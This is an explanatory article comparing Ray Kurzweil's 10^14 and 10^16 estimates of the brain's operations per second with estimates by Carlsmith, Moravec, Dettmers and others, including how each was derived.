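# Kurzweil's lower estimate of the brain's computing power: 10^14 operations per second

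## What did Kurzweil say about the brain's computing power in 2024?

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist at Google who has predicted since 1999 that computers will match human intelligence by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (June 2024), he estimated that the human brain performs on the order of 10^14 (a hundred trillion) calculations per second. His better-known estimate, from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), is 10^16, a hundred times higher.

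The number matters because of how Kurzweil makes forecasts. For decades he has tracked price-performance, the number of calculations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, which has grown along a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart. In a June 2024 radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, he said he had used this chart for most of his predictions. His 2005 book dates the "singularity", the merging of human and machine intelligence, to about 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, that date appears to rest largely on extrapolated hardware progress, along with a guess about how much computation it would take to disrupt human society.

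A forecast of this type depends on how fast computing gets cheaper and how much computing is enough. An estimate of the brain's computing power is the obvious choice for the second input. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil estimates that the price-performance of computing doubles about every sixteen months. At that rate, a hundredfold change in the brain estimate makes a difference of nearly nine years in when a fixed budget can buy that much computing.

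### What counts as an operation

A neuron is a nerve cell that signals by sending brief electrical pulses, or spikes, along a fibre. Its firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second. The signal passes to other neurons through connections called synapses, which differ in strength, and much of learning consists of changes to those strengths. Kurzweil gives a speed of several hundred cycles per second for neural processing, against several billion for digital technology, but the brain compensates by doing many things at once. In an earlier piece, Edge's *The Singularity*, he described a hundred trillion things going on simultaneously in the brain's connections, for a total of 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second. That hundred trillion is a number of connections, but it is easily confused with the hundred trillion operations per second in his 2024 book.

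A computer has an operation count because engineers built it to execute instructions in time with a clock, but even for computers the unit is loosely defined. The blogger polymath07 (2024), who spent a career speeding up computer code, calls a "calculation" a slippery item in *Will our children become cyborgs?* On the mainframes of the 1960s and 1970s, moving a number might take one clock cycle and adding two numbers six, and storing the result took another instruction. Millions of instructions per second therefore poorly measured a machine's work, and in the 1970s the industry switched to counting floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. Most authors now use floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), while Kurzweil writes "calculations" or "computations" per second.

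Because a brain doesn't execute instructions, estimating its operations per second requires choosing a kind of event in it, working out how often that event happens, and deciding how many computer operations each one counts as. The event might be a spike, the arrival of a spike at a synapse, or a chemical change inside the cell, and these happen at very different rates. Dettmers (2015), comparing the brain with deep learning, emphasized the chemical changes, arguing that proteins inside a neuron, combined with the local electric potential, process a lot of information even when the neuron doesn't fire.

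Other estimates don't rely on counting events. The computer scientist Merkle starts from energy. The brain uses about 25 watts, of which he allows 10 for useful computation, and he divides that by the energy of one basic operation to get a rate. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures communication in "traversed edges per second", a benchmark of how quickly a machine moves information around a network. Estimates depend so much on choices like these that authors usually give only a power of ten. A trillion is 10^12, a hundred trillion is 10^14 and ten thousand trillion is 10^16. Each increase of one in the exponent is an order of magnitude.

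### The estimate in the book

In a passage from *The Singularity Is Nearer* quoted on Goodreads, Kurzweil refers back to his earlier estimate that the brain performs roughly 10^14 computations per second, counted "at the level of neurons". By his figures, $1,000 bought at most 130 trillion computations per second in 2023. He adds that if the 2000–2023 trend continues, the same sum in 2053 will buy about 7 million times the computing capacity of an unenhanced brain.

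Goodreads prints the figure as "1014", without the superscript, but the arithmetic shows that Kurzweil meant 10^14. Thirty years of doubling every sixteen months multiplies 130 trillion by roughly 6 million, which gives about 7.7 × 10^20. That is between 7 and 8 million times 10^14, close to his own result. If he had used 10^16, the multiple would have been about 77,000. So Kurzweil uses 10^14 in a calculation in the 2024 book and doesn't just mention it in passing.

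His 130 trillion is 1.3 × 10^14, so by the lower estimate $1,000 already bought slightly more than one brain's worth of computing in 2023. Early in the second chapter, "Reinventing Intelligence", Kurzweil credits a Google Cloud A3 virtual machine with roughly 2.6 × 10^19 operations per second in 2023, which equals 260,000 brains at the lower figure and 2,600 at the higher one. On his numbers, the choice between 10^14 and 10^16 makes a large difference to what a private person can afford, but very little to whether enough hardware exists somewhere.

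The phrase "at the level of neurons" suggests that Kurzweil counts the signals neurons exchange but not the chemistry inside them. This fits the definition of human-level AI he gave Science Friday: a computer that can do anything a human can do. That standard, functional equivalence, concerns performance, so a machine could meet it without copying any part of a brain. Brain emulation, simulating a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, could require far more computing power.

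Readers have disagreed about whether the new figure replaced the old one. polymath07 reports it as a notable change, with 10^16 in 2005 and 10^14 as the "current estimate". Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) still describes Kurzweil as "consistently" estimating the brain at 10^16, but it cites the 2005 book for this, and the passage on Goodreads contradicts it. Kurzweil's own 2005 material already mentioned estimates a hundred times below 10^16, so the lower figure was not new in 2024. He does not retract 10^16 in the Goodreads passage. Most likely, he moved his working figure from one end of a range he already knew to the other.

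Lowering the estimate affects how accurate Kurzweil's 2005 forecast looks. Letters from Prometheus points out that, on that forecast, $1,000 should have bought about 10^16 operations per second in 2023, and that by Kurzweil's own data the real figure was two orders of magnitude lower. His estimate for the brain fell by the same factor, so $1,000 bought the computing power of a brain on time if the brain needs 10^14 operations per second, but not if it needs 10^16. This doesn't show why Kurzweil chose the lower number, but anyone scoring the old forecast has to say which estimate they are using.

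### If 10^14 is too low

According to polymath07, Kurzweil says at least a couple of times in the book that if 10^14 calculations per second turns out not to be enough, there will "soon" afterwards be enough computing capacity to simulate the protein activity in every neuron of a brain. This is a reply to the sort of objection Dettmers raised. The science writer Sam Kean raised a similar question in *We Are the Borg*, his review of the book in The American Scholar. He asked whether it would be enough to replicate the network connections between neurons, which he thinks is doable, or whether a simulation of human thought would need all the biomolecular detail, which is much harder. Kean adds that Kurzweil admits he has only a vague idea of how human cognition works.

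The reply is weaker the further Kurzweil's lower figure falls below what the brain needs. If computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, it grows tenfold in about four and a half years. polymath07 fits a line to the chart in the book and gets a slightly slower pace, tenfold every five years. If the brain needs 10^16 operations per second, the same money will buy enough hardware nine or ten years later than Kurzweil's lower figure implies. If simulating the proteins takes a million times 10^14, the delay is closer to thirty years. "Soon" is a fair description of the first delay but a generous one of the second. In either case, someone willing to pay for a very large machine could avoid much of the wait, so the reply is more convincing about what a government or a big company could run than about what $1,000 will buy.

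It also addresses only an objection about quantity. polymath07 also objects that nobody knows the algorithm, asking, "What is the algorithm of consciousness?" The blogger faults Kurzweil for covering the cerebellum too quickly, though it holds about three quarters of the brain's neurons, and for leaving out the limbic system, which is a hundredth of the brain but, in the blogger's view, necessary for making any decision. More computing power lets a programmer simulate more detail, but the programmer still has to know which details matter. Kurzweil conceded part of this in the piece for Edge, where he said that observers broadly accepted his expectations about hardware and that the more controversial question was whether the software would exist.

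### "About a trillion calculations per second"

While promoting the book, Kurzweil twice gave a number lower than both 10^14 and 10^16. In his TED talk *The Last 6 Decades of AI*, Kurzweil (2024) recalled how he arrived at 2029 as the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), his term for human-level AI. He had figured that it would need "about a trillion calculations per second". He told Science Friday nearly the same thing about what it would take "to achieve what human beings could do". Taken literally, a trillion (10^12) is a hundredth of the book's figure of 10^14.

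Kurzweil may have meant a trillion calculations per second per dollar. He made both remarks just after describing his price-performance chart, and he tends to leave out "per dollar" when he talks about that chart. At TED he gave the 1939 starting point as 0.000007 calculations per second per constant dollar, but then cited "130 billion calculations per second" for a Google computer and "half a trillion" for a new Nvidia chip without mentioning dollars. Those figures should also be per dollar. *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil's own summary of the book, gives the half-trillion figure as a rate per constant dollar. The 75-quadrillion-fold growth he often cites is also roughly the ratio of half a trillion to 0.000007. A trillion per dollar is also the top line of the chart in the book's introduction.

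The dates also suggest that Kurzweil meant a trillion calculations per second per dollar. Starting from 130 billion per dollar in 2023 and doubling every sixteen months, price-performance reaches a trillion in about 2027, close to his 2029 date for human-level AI. If he meant a trillion in total, the forecast is very hard to explain, because that much computing cost less than $8 at 2023 prices. Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* lists a prediction from his 1999 book that a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second by 2009. If that had been his threshold for human-level AI, he would have been predicting the hardware twenty years before the AI.

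Still, the wording in both places is about what AGI needs, and a per-dollar figure gives a computing requirement only when combined with a budget. At a trillion per dollar, 10^14 costs $100 and 10^16 costs $10,000, but Kurzweil named neither sum. The per-dollar reading also doesn't match his earlier Edge piece, in which $1,000 bought 20 million billion calculations per second, or 20 trillion per dollar. A trillion per dollar is still the more likely meaning, but he did not say so, and it would be a mistake to quote 10^12 as a third Kurzweil estimate of the brain.

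In March 2025, at the MWC conference in Barcelona, Kurzweil again derived the 2029 date from price-performance, this time without giving a figure for the brain or AGI. The machine transcript of the speech in LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil* garbles the chart's figures. It gives 0.00007 calculations per second per dollar for the 1939 computer and 0.00005 for a current Nvidia chip, which would be a decline, yet it also gives the usual 75-quadrillion-fold increase.

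## Where do 10^16 and 10^14 come from?

Kurzweil reached 10^16 by counting connections in the brain, and 10^14 by scaling up from parts of the brain whose work engineers had reproduced in software. Both calculations are short and were in print by 2005.

### Counting connections

The higher figure goes back at least to a Library Journal column in which Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, multiplied three numbers. He took the brain to have 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each, which makes 100 trillion connections. All of them work at the same time, and he gave each a speed of about 200 computations per second:

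10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

Kurzweil used the same multiplication in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and repeated it unchanged in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Both times he called the result conservatively high, meaning that it probably overstates the computing power needed, which would make his forecasts too late. In 1999 he added that other estimates were lower by one to three orders of magnitude. That puts them between 2 × 10^13 and 2 × 10^15, a range that includes the 10^14 he used himself a quarter of a century later.

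The number of connections is the more reliable part of the calculation. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* cites an average of 7,000 synapses per neuron, seven times Kurzweil's number, but that average comes from research on only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The neocortex has roughly 20 billion neurons, which gives it 1.4 × 10^14 synapses. Estimates for the whole adult brain run from 10^14 to 5 × 10^14, so Kurzweil's total of 10^14 is at the bottom of the range and could be about five times too low.

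The speed of 200 per second is much less certain. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil gets the same rate from a neuron's reset time, the pause it needs before it can fire again, which he puts at five milliseconds. That pause limits a neuron to 200 firings a second, so multiplying the number of connections by 200 assumes that every neuron is always firing at its maximum rate.

Real neurons fire far less often, averaging between 0.1 and 2 spikes per second according to AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*. If one spike per second replaces the 200 in Kurzweil's multiplication and nothing else changes, 2 × 10^16 becomes 10^14. This shows how much the result depends on the firing rate, but it doesn't by itself establish how Kurzweil arrived at the figure in his 2024 book. AI Impacts multiplies its firing rates by its own count of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and gets between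 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 signals per second.

Whether to use the average or the maximum rate depends on how the computer does the work. A program that recalculates every connection at fixed intervals uses operations on inactive connections too, and tracking timing to within five milliseconds requires 200 recalculations a second. If a program calculates only when a spike arrives, the number of operations depends on the average rate. The average gives 10^14 operations only if each arriving signal takes one operation. At a hundred operations per signal, the total is again 10^16.

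### What Kurzweil was counting

The "calculations" in the 1992 column are those a neural network performs at each connection, typically a multiplication and an addition. Kurzweil compared the brain with the Ricoh RN100, a specialized neural computer that handled 128 million connection computations per second, and concluded that the brain was 150 million times faster.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil notes that his price projections from 2000 onwards assume connection calculations, which he considered at least 100 times less expensive than a Pentium processor's general-purpose calculations, particularly on partly analog hardware. By that conversion, hardware for 2 × 10^16 connection calculations per second would cost no more than hardware for 2 × 10^14 general-purpose ones. An estimate of 10^14 ordinary computer instructions per second is therefore much closer to his old figure than it looks from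 the exponents alone.

### Scaling up from parts of the brain

Kurzweil changed his method for the 2005 book. In the third chapter, he looks for brain regions that researchers understood well enough to imitate, estimates how much computing the imitation needs, and scales the result up to the whole brain based on the region's share of it. He calls this functional simulation, because the program has to reproduce what the region does but can ignore how each neuron does it. He compares this to implantable devices that take over a job of the pancreas by measuring glucose and releasing insulin, without simulating islet cells.

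His first example comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million fibres run from it to the brain, each signalling an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina seems to process about ten images per second. Robot vision programs need around 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in video. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions per second. Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second.

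Kurzweil keeps the figure of a billion instructions per second but scales it by weight. He counts only the fifth of the retina's depth that processes the image, about 0.02 grams of neurons, and calculates that the brain is 75,000 times heavier. Multiplying the billion by 75,000 gives 7.5 × 10^13, which he rounds to 10^14.

Scaling by the number of neurons gives a different answer. By Moravec's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so the same billion instructions per second would scale up to 10^12. Merkle scaled by neurons and got between 10^12 and 10^14, because the brain counts he used ranged from 10^10 to 10^12. Size may be the better guide if the connections do most of the computing, as Kurzweil believes, since they and the fibres leading to them take up much of the brain's volume. But the choice between size and neuron count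 can by itself change the result by a factor of 100, the same as the difference between Kurzweil's two figures.

Moravec's number allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. He also checked the number against the brain's memory. At one byte per synapse, 100 trillion synapses hold 100 million megabytes. Computers have tended to have about one megabyte for every million instructions per second, so this much memory also implies 10^14 instructions per second. The ratio holds, as Moravec pointed out, because people build computers to respond on human timescales, so the agreement is weak evidence about the brain.

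The second example in Kurzweil's chapter is hearing. Lloyd Watts and his colleagues had written software that imitates parts of the human auditory system, including the circuits that locate a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear. Watts estimated that doing this as well as a person takes 10^11 calculations per second. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so Kurzweil multiplies by 1,000 and again gets 10^14. Since 0.1 percent is a minimum, the multiplier could be smaller. If the regions held 1 percent of the neurons, the answer would be 10^13. The estimate could also be too low, because Watts's figure covers a single task and the same neurons may perform others.

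Kurzweil's third estimate uses a University of Texas simulation of part of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The simulated part had 10,000 neurons and needed 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron. Multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives 10^15 for the whole brain, ten times the other two results. The cerebellum is a reasonable place to sample because it holds more than half of the brain's neurons. But it is also unusually repetitive, with a basic wiring pattern that Kurzweil says recurs billions of times, and a neuron elsewhere might take more computation to simulate.

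Kurzweil treats the closeness of the three results as support for the method. It is some support, because the results come from different researchers working on different tissue. But all three regions were included because someone had managed to imitate them, and the calculation assumes that the areas behind language or planning need no more computing for their size than these three do. If the regions that engineers understood first are also simpler, all three estimates are too low for the same reason, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

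### The safety margin and the cost of copying a person

The three examples gave Kurzweil a range of 10^14 to 10^15. He chose 10^16 for the rest of the book, which he called more conservative, explaining that the reverse engineering of the brain was still at an early stage. His 2005 figure of 10^16 therefore includes a safety margin of ten to a hundred times. He considered anything from 10^14 to 10^16 likely to be enough for functional equivalence.

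The margin made little difference to Kurzweil's forecasts. In the 2001 essay, he estimated that computing would take about six years to improve by a factor of 100, and less time later in the century. In the 2005 book, he wrote that even an estimate a thousand times too low would delay the singularity by only about eight years. Those delays are short because he expected price-performance to improve faster and faster. At the sixteen-month doubling time he uses in the 2024 book, improving by a factor of a thousand takes about thirteen years.

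He set a much higher figure for "uploading" a particular person, which means capturing that person's knowledge, skills and personality in a computer. Kurzweil thought that preserving what makes one brain different from another might require simulating individual neurons and their parts, so he went back to counting connections. With 10^14 connections and a reset time of five milliseconds, he got about 10^16 "synaptic transactions" per second (2 × 10^16 before rounding). Detailed models of neurons suggested that reproducing each transaction takes about 1,000 calculations, because signals interact in complicated ways in the dendrites, the branching fibres that receive a neuron's input. This gives 10^19 calculations per second, which he regarded as an upper bound.

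10^16 appears twice in the same chapter of the 2005 book, with different meanings. As the requirement for functional equivalence, it comes from scaling up from brain regions and adding a margin. In the calculation for uploading, it is the number of events at synapses, each of which requires a thousand calculations. From 1992 to 2001, Kurzweil had estimated the whole brain's capacity by multiplying neurons by connections by firing rate. In the 2005 book, that multiplication is one step in the uploading calculation, which gives a figure a thousand times higher. A reader who quotes 10^16 from the 2005 book and explains it as the product of those three numbers is giving the derivation from the earlier work.

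### Did Kurzweil lower his estimate?

The number Kurzweil calculates with fell from 2 × 10^16 in 2001 to 10^16 in 2005 and 10^14 in 2024. This could mean that he changed his mind about the brain. The old multiplication can't produce 10^14 with the old inputs. Even at the several hundred cycles per second he gives in the 2024 book, a hundred trillion connections would make more than 10^16 calculations per second. To get 10^14 from the connections, he would have to replace the speed a neuron can reach with the much lower rate at which it usually fires, which would be a real revision of the estimate he published in 1992.

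On the other reading, he dropped the safety margin. Two of the three examples in the 2005 chapter support this, since they come out at 10^14. So does his 2005 remark about estimates a hundred times lower, in the Q&A on the website of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. He took those estimates seriously at the time, and remarked in the book that IBM's Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer then under construction with a projected speed of 3.6 × 10^14 calculations per second, already exceeded the lower estimates. In the passage from the 2024 book, he calls 10^14 an earlier estimate of his own, which is odd if he means the headline figure of 2005 but makes sense if he means the results it was based on.

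For functional equivalence, the second reading fits the record better. Both readings can be true, though, because evidence that neurons fire slowly would be a good reason to stop adding a margin. Kurzweil lowered the figure he uses, but he did not necessarily change his view of how much computing power the brain requires.

Without the margin, the figure is more likely to be too low than too high. In 2005 Kurzweil could say that the brain would probably need less computing power than he had assumed. But his 2024 figure of 10^14 is the bottom of his 2005 range, and the estimate from the cerebellum simulation was ten times higher.

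## How do these figures compare with other estimates?

The best-known estimate since Kurzweil's 2005 figure comes from Carlsmith (2020), who concluded in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. That is a tenth of Kurzweil's 2005 figure and ten times his 2024 one.

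Carlsmith trained as a philosopher and wrote the report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making foundation that wanted to forecast when AI might match people at various tasks. He consulted more than 30 experts, but warned that they were not a representative sample and that his selection method may have favoured people who think the brain needs less computing.

Joseph Carlsmith put the chance that matching the brain's performance on tasks takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent. His estimate most relevant to 10^14 is a median of about 10^15 FLOP/s for running one particular type of brain model. By that estimate, 10^14 would probably be too little for such a model, though a machine that worked differently might need less.

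### Enough computing, not equivalent computing

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can perform, such as solving a complex software problem or reviewing a scientific paper. Only the inputs and outputs count, so the machine doesn't have to be conscious or work the way a brain does. This standard is close to what Kurzweil calls functional equivalence. Carlsmith also assumes that the machine has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy, which real computers often can't do.

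He compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs by looking at the only existing bridge across the river. If the old bridge is brick, the same number of bricks would be enough, though a better design might use fewer. If it is steel, no single number of bricks is "equivalent" to it, and for the same reason he avoids saying how many operations per second the brain performs. Kurzweil does give such a number, so the two estimates are comparable only if Kurzweil's is read as an amount that would be enough.

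### Adding up the signals

Carlsmith puts the most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the cost of modelling the brain's own processes. To decide which processes to include, he reasons that anything happening inside a cell can affect a person's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can leave out or summarize the rest. The main sum is:

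10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The firing rate is far below the 200 per second in Kurzweil's earlier calculation, mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

The low figure of one FLOP per spike treats a signal's arrival as a single addition that raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount set by the strength of the synapse. The high figure of 100 includes the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOPs for the way each signal's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The rest allows for anything else the simple model leaves out.

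A model of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires. Using the simple threshold function common in artificial neural networks, 100 times a second for each of 10^11 neurons, takes 10^13 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the electric currents across a neuron's membrane, takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^17 FLOP/s in total. Carlsmith thinks that much detail is probably unnecessary.

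He expects learning to fit within the same range, though he considers it one of the largest uncertainties. In artificial networks, the standard training method roughly doubles the computation needed for each pass through the network. He expects the brain's other signals, such as slowly diffusing chemicals and the activity of non-neuronal cells, to add little to the total because they tend to be slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

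Carlsmith says he did not analyse synapses, firing and learning independently, so it is less reassuring that his estimates for all three come out at up to 10^17 FLOP/s. He started from one FLOP per spike and then checked how much a hundredfold allowance would cover.

Within this range, 10^14 is ten times the bottom and 10^16 is a tenth of the top. The allowance of 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike alone spans a factor of 100, the same as the gap between the two figures, and neuroscientists have not settled how much computing one signal requires.

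Many older estimates, including Kurzweil's from 1999, use the same multiplication. Those Carlsmith lists range from 10^12 to 10^17, mainly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates. Having many such estimates adds little support, because they would all be wrong if the basic approach were wrong.

### Checks from other directions

Kurzweil's 2005 approach of scaling up from a brain region is an example of what Carlsmith calls the functional method. Carlsmith applied the method to newer software, neural networks that predict the spikes leaving the retina. These would need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, compared with Moravec's estimate of a billion. Scaling up to the whole brain by size, number of neurons or number of synapses gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s from the networks and 10^12 to 10^15 from Moravec's estimate. Part of the gap may be because Moravec wanted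 a program that detects edges and movement, whereas the networks have to predict the spikes themselves. Carlsmith also suspects that the networks are larger than they need to be, and treats their high totals as weak evidence.

Carlsmith's other example is an image classifier, EfficientNet-B2, which uses about 10^9 FLOPs per image. People can recognize about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, he multiplies this by 100 to account for fully human-level recognition. He also assumes that the task uses 1 percent of the visual cortex's capacity, which is 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the whole brain's. The result is 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and other assumptions widen the range to between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17. He compares the exercise to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" and calls his inputs "very made-up".

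The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the brain's computing power. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. An ordinary FLOP on 8-bit numbers erases at least eight bits, so an ideal computer using the same power could perform at most about 10^21 FLOPs per second. With today's multiplier circuit designs, which erase many more bits per FLOP, the maximum would be about 10^19.

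Matching a brain could take more computing than this figure, because the brain may not do anything that resembles a FLOP, and because a computer can in theory carry out long calculations while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely, partly because the brain seems to operate far from the physical limit. A typical spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit.

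The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. In his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith describes two attempts, neither of which he had checked. AI Impacts started from its estimate of the brain's traversed edges per second and applied the ratio of computing to communication in eight supercomputers, which gave 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely compared the brain with a single Nvidia V100 chip and found that the brain's communication capacity looked no better than the chip's, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The two results are at least a factor of 100 apart, so we can't yet use this method to choose between Kurzweil's figures.

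### Why some estimates are far higher

Most of the highest estimates are for the computing power needed to simulate a brain. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) estimated this for different levels of detail, and Carlsmith summarizes their results. By their estimates, modelling groups of neurons takes 10^15 FLOP/s, and modelling individual neurons and their spikes takes 10^18. Including the metabolome, the small molecules taking part in a cell's chemistry, raises the figure to 10^25. Reproducing the random behaviour of single molecules takes 10^43.

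In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that emulation would require a level of detail between spiking neurons and the metabolome, which would take 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second. Even the bottom of that range is 100 times Kurzweil's higher figure. But the attendees were probably not typical of neuroscientists, and they were discussing emulation, which is a stricter standard than functional equivalence.

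Some simulations also recalculate every synapse at fixed intervals. At one update per millisecond, that takes 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, even without added biological detail. Carlsmith's main sum counts only arriving spikes, which are 1,000 to 10,000 times less frequent than these updates, and he acknowledges that this choice is a large reason his range is low.

Dettmers reached about 10^21 in 2015 by counting more of what happens inside a neuron. Dendrites can produce their own spikes, so a branch can combine and transform its inputs before they reach the cell body. Dettmers therefore compared a single neuron to a small convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, and considered the total a lower bound. Later measurements in living animals give this argument some support. One set found that dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

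Dettmers's total of 10^21 happens to equal the limit for an ideal computer doing 8-bit arithmetic on the brain's power supply. If the brain's own work consisted of such operations, it would have to be about as efficient as physics allows. This doesn't refute Dettmers, because simulating a physical process can take far more operations than the process itself performs. But it suggests that 10^21 is better read as the computing needed to simulate a brain than as the amount of useful computing a brain does.

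David Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) found more direct evidence of complexity when they trained neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed a seven-layer network to predict the neuron's voltage and spikes to the millisecond. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse whose response depends on voltage, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Running one such network for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons would therefore take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

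### Would the extra detail matter?

Carlsmith calls the Beniaguev result interesting evidence for very high figures, but not strong evidence on its own. The researchers thought a smaller network could probably predict the neuron too. They also demanded very precise predictions, and a brain may not depend on the exact timing of every spike. Needing a large network to predict a neuron also doesn't show that the neuron can do everything the network can. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which can't be used as a supercomputer even though forecasters may need one to predict it.

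To avoid this objection, the researchers proposed trying to teach a real neuron a task that such a network can perform, like classifying handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that simple models leave out a lot of useful computing. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

Carlsmith also reports a more general argument from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOPs, and deciding whether the sum is high enough to fire takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are instead divided among ten dendritic branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and transforms the result before passing it on, the neuron can do more interesting things, but the total rises only to 1,120 FLOPs. Because dendrites branch like a tree, the number of these extra steps can't exceed the number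 of inputs, which limits the increase to about a factor of 11.

This is a good reply to the claim that dendrites must add many orders of magnitude, but it works best for a model that already processes every input at every time step. Carlsmith's main calculation counts only the spikes that arrive, which is about one per millisecond for a neuron with 1,000 inputs that each receive one spike per second. Carlsmith concedes that if a hundred or a thousand dendritic branches each needed a fresh calculation every millisecond, the computation required could easily rise by a factor of 100 to 1,000. He notes that most models use fewer branches and that a program may not have to recalculate them so often. Still, he considers dendrites probably the largest uncertainty in how much computation it takes to work out when neurons fire.

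Some evidence suggests that brains can be modelled roughly. About 30 neurons produce the rhythms that control the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters, and simulations with very different synapse strengths and cell properties produce nearly the same rhythms. On the other hand, researchers had mapped the connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* by 1986, but in 2020 they still had no simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. A shortage of computing power doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, so the worm is better evidence of how little people understand about neurons than of how many FLOP/s it takes to simulate them.

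### Why 10^14 might be enough

Carlsmith finds the reasons for going below his range more convincing than those for going above it. One reason to go lower is redundancy. Individual neurons are noisy, and the brain often seems to use many of them to represent the same thing. He cites work suggesting that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. If a program could calculate those variables directly, it might need far less computing than one that tracked every synapse.

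Carlsmith also applies the mechanistic method to a computer chip, the V100. He imagines someone who doesn't understand the chip and budgets one FLOP for each of its 20 billion transistors per clock cycle. The estimate would be 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the chip's actual capacity of 10^14. Counting synapses could overstate the brain's requirements in the same way. It may not, because a synapse isn't a transistor, and someone who picks the wrong level of detail can also miss something essential.

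Eric Drexler (2019) compared AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar work and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough to match the brain. Some of his comparisons gave lower figures. A speech-recognition system used 10^9 FLOP/s for a task that he thought occupied more than 0.1 percent of the brain, which implies no more than 10^12 for the whole brain. A translation system gave 10^13. As with the image classifier, these results depend on a guess about how much of the brain a task uses.

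Kurzweil also reached 10^14 another way. According to Carlsmith, Kurzweil's 2012 book proposed that the neocortex consists of many similar "pattern recognizers". Emulating one would take about 3,000 calculations per cycle at 100 cycles per second, or 300,000 calculations per second, so his total of 10^14 implies roughly 300 million of them. This calculation could be the earlier estimate that Kurzweil refers to in *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He had published 10^14 as a result in its own right twelve years before that book. But the calculation covers only the neocortex, which holds about a fifth of the brain's neurons.

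### The estimates side by side

Many of these figures are estimates of different quantities, so they can differ widely without contradicting each other. Emulating a brain could take 10^18 operations per second even if a machine could do the brain's work with 10^14.

| Author | Year | What the machine must match | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1998 | The brain's performance | Scale up from the retina | 10^14 |
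| Kurzweil | 1999 | The brain's total capacity | Connections × 200 per second | 2 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The brain's performance | Scale up from three regions, then add a margin | 10^14 to 10^15; 10^16 with the margin |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | A particular person | Synaptic events × 1,000 calculations | 10^19 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | A brain's internal activity | Simulate it at a chosen level of detail | 10^15 to 10^43 |
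| Kurzweil | 2012 | The neocortex's pattern recognition | Add up its pattern recognizers | 10^14 |
| Dettmers | 2015 | Processing inside and between neurons | Treat neurons as convolutional networks | At least 10^21 |
| Drexler | 2019 | The brain's performance | Scale up from AI systems | 10^15 |
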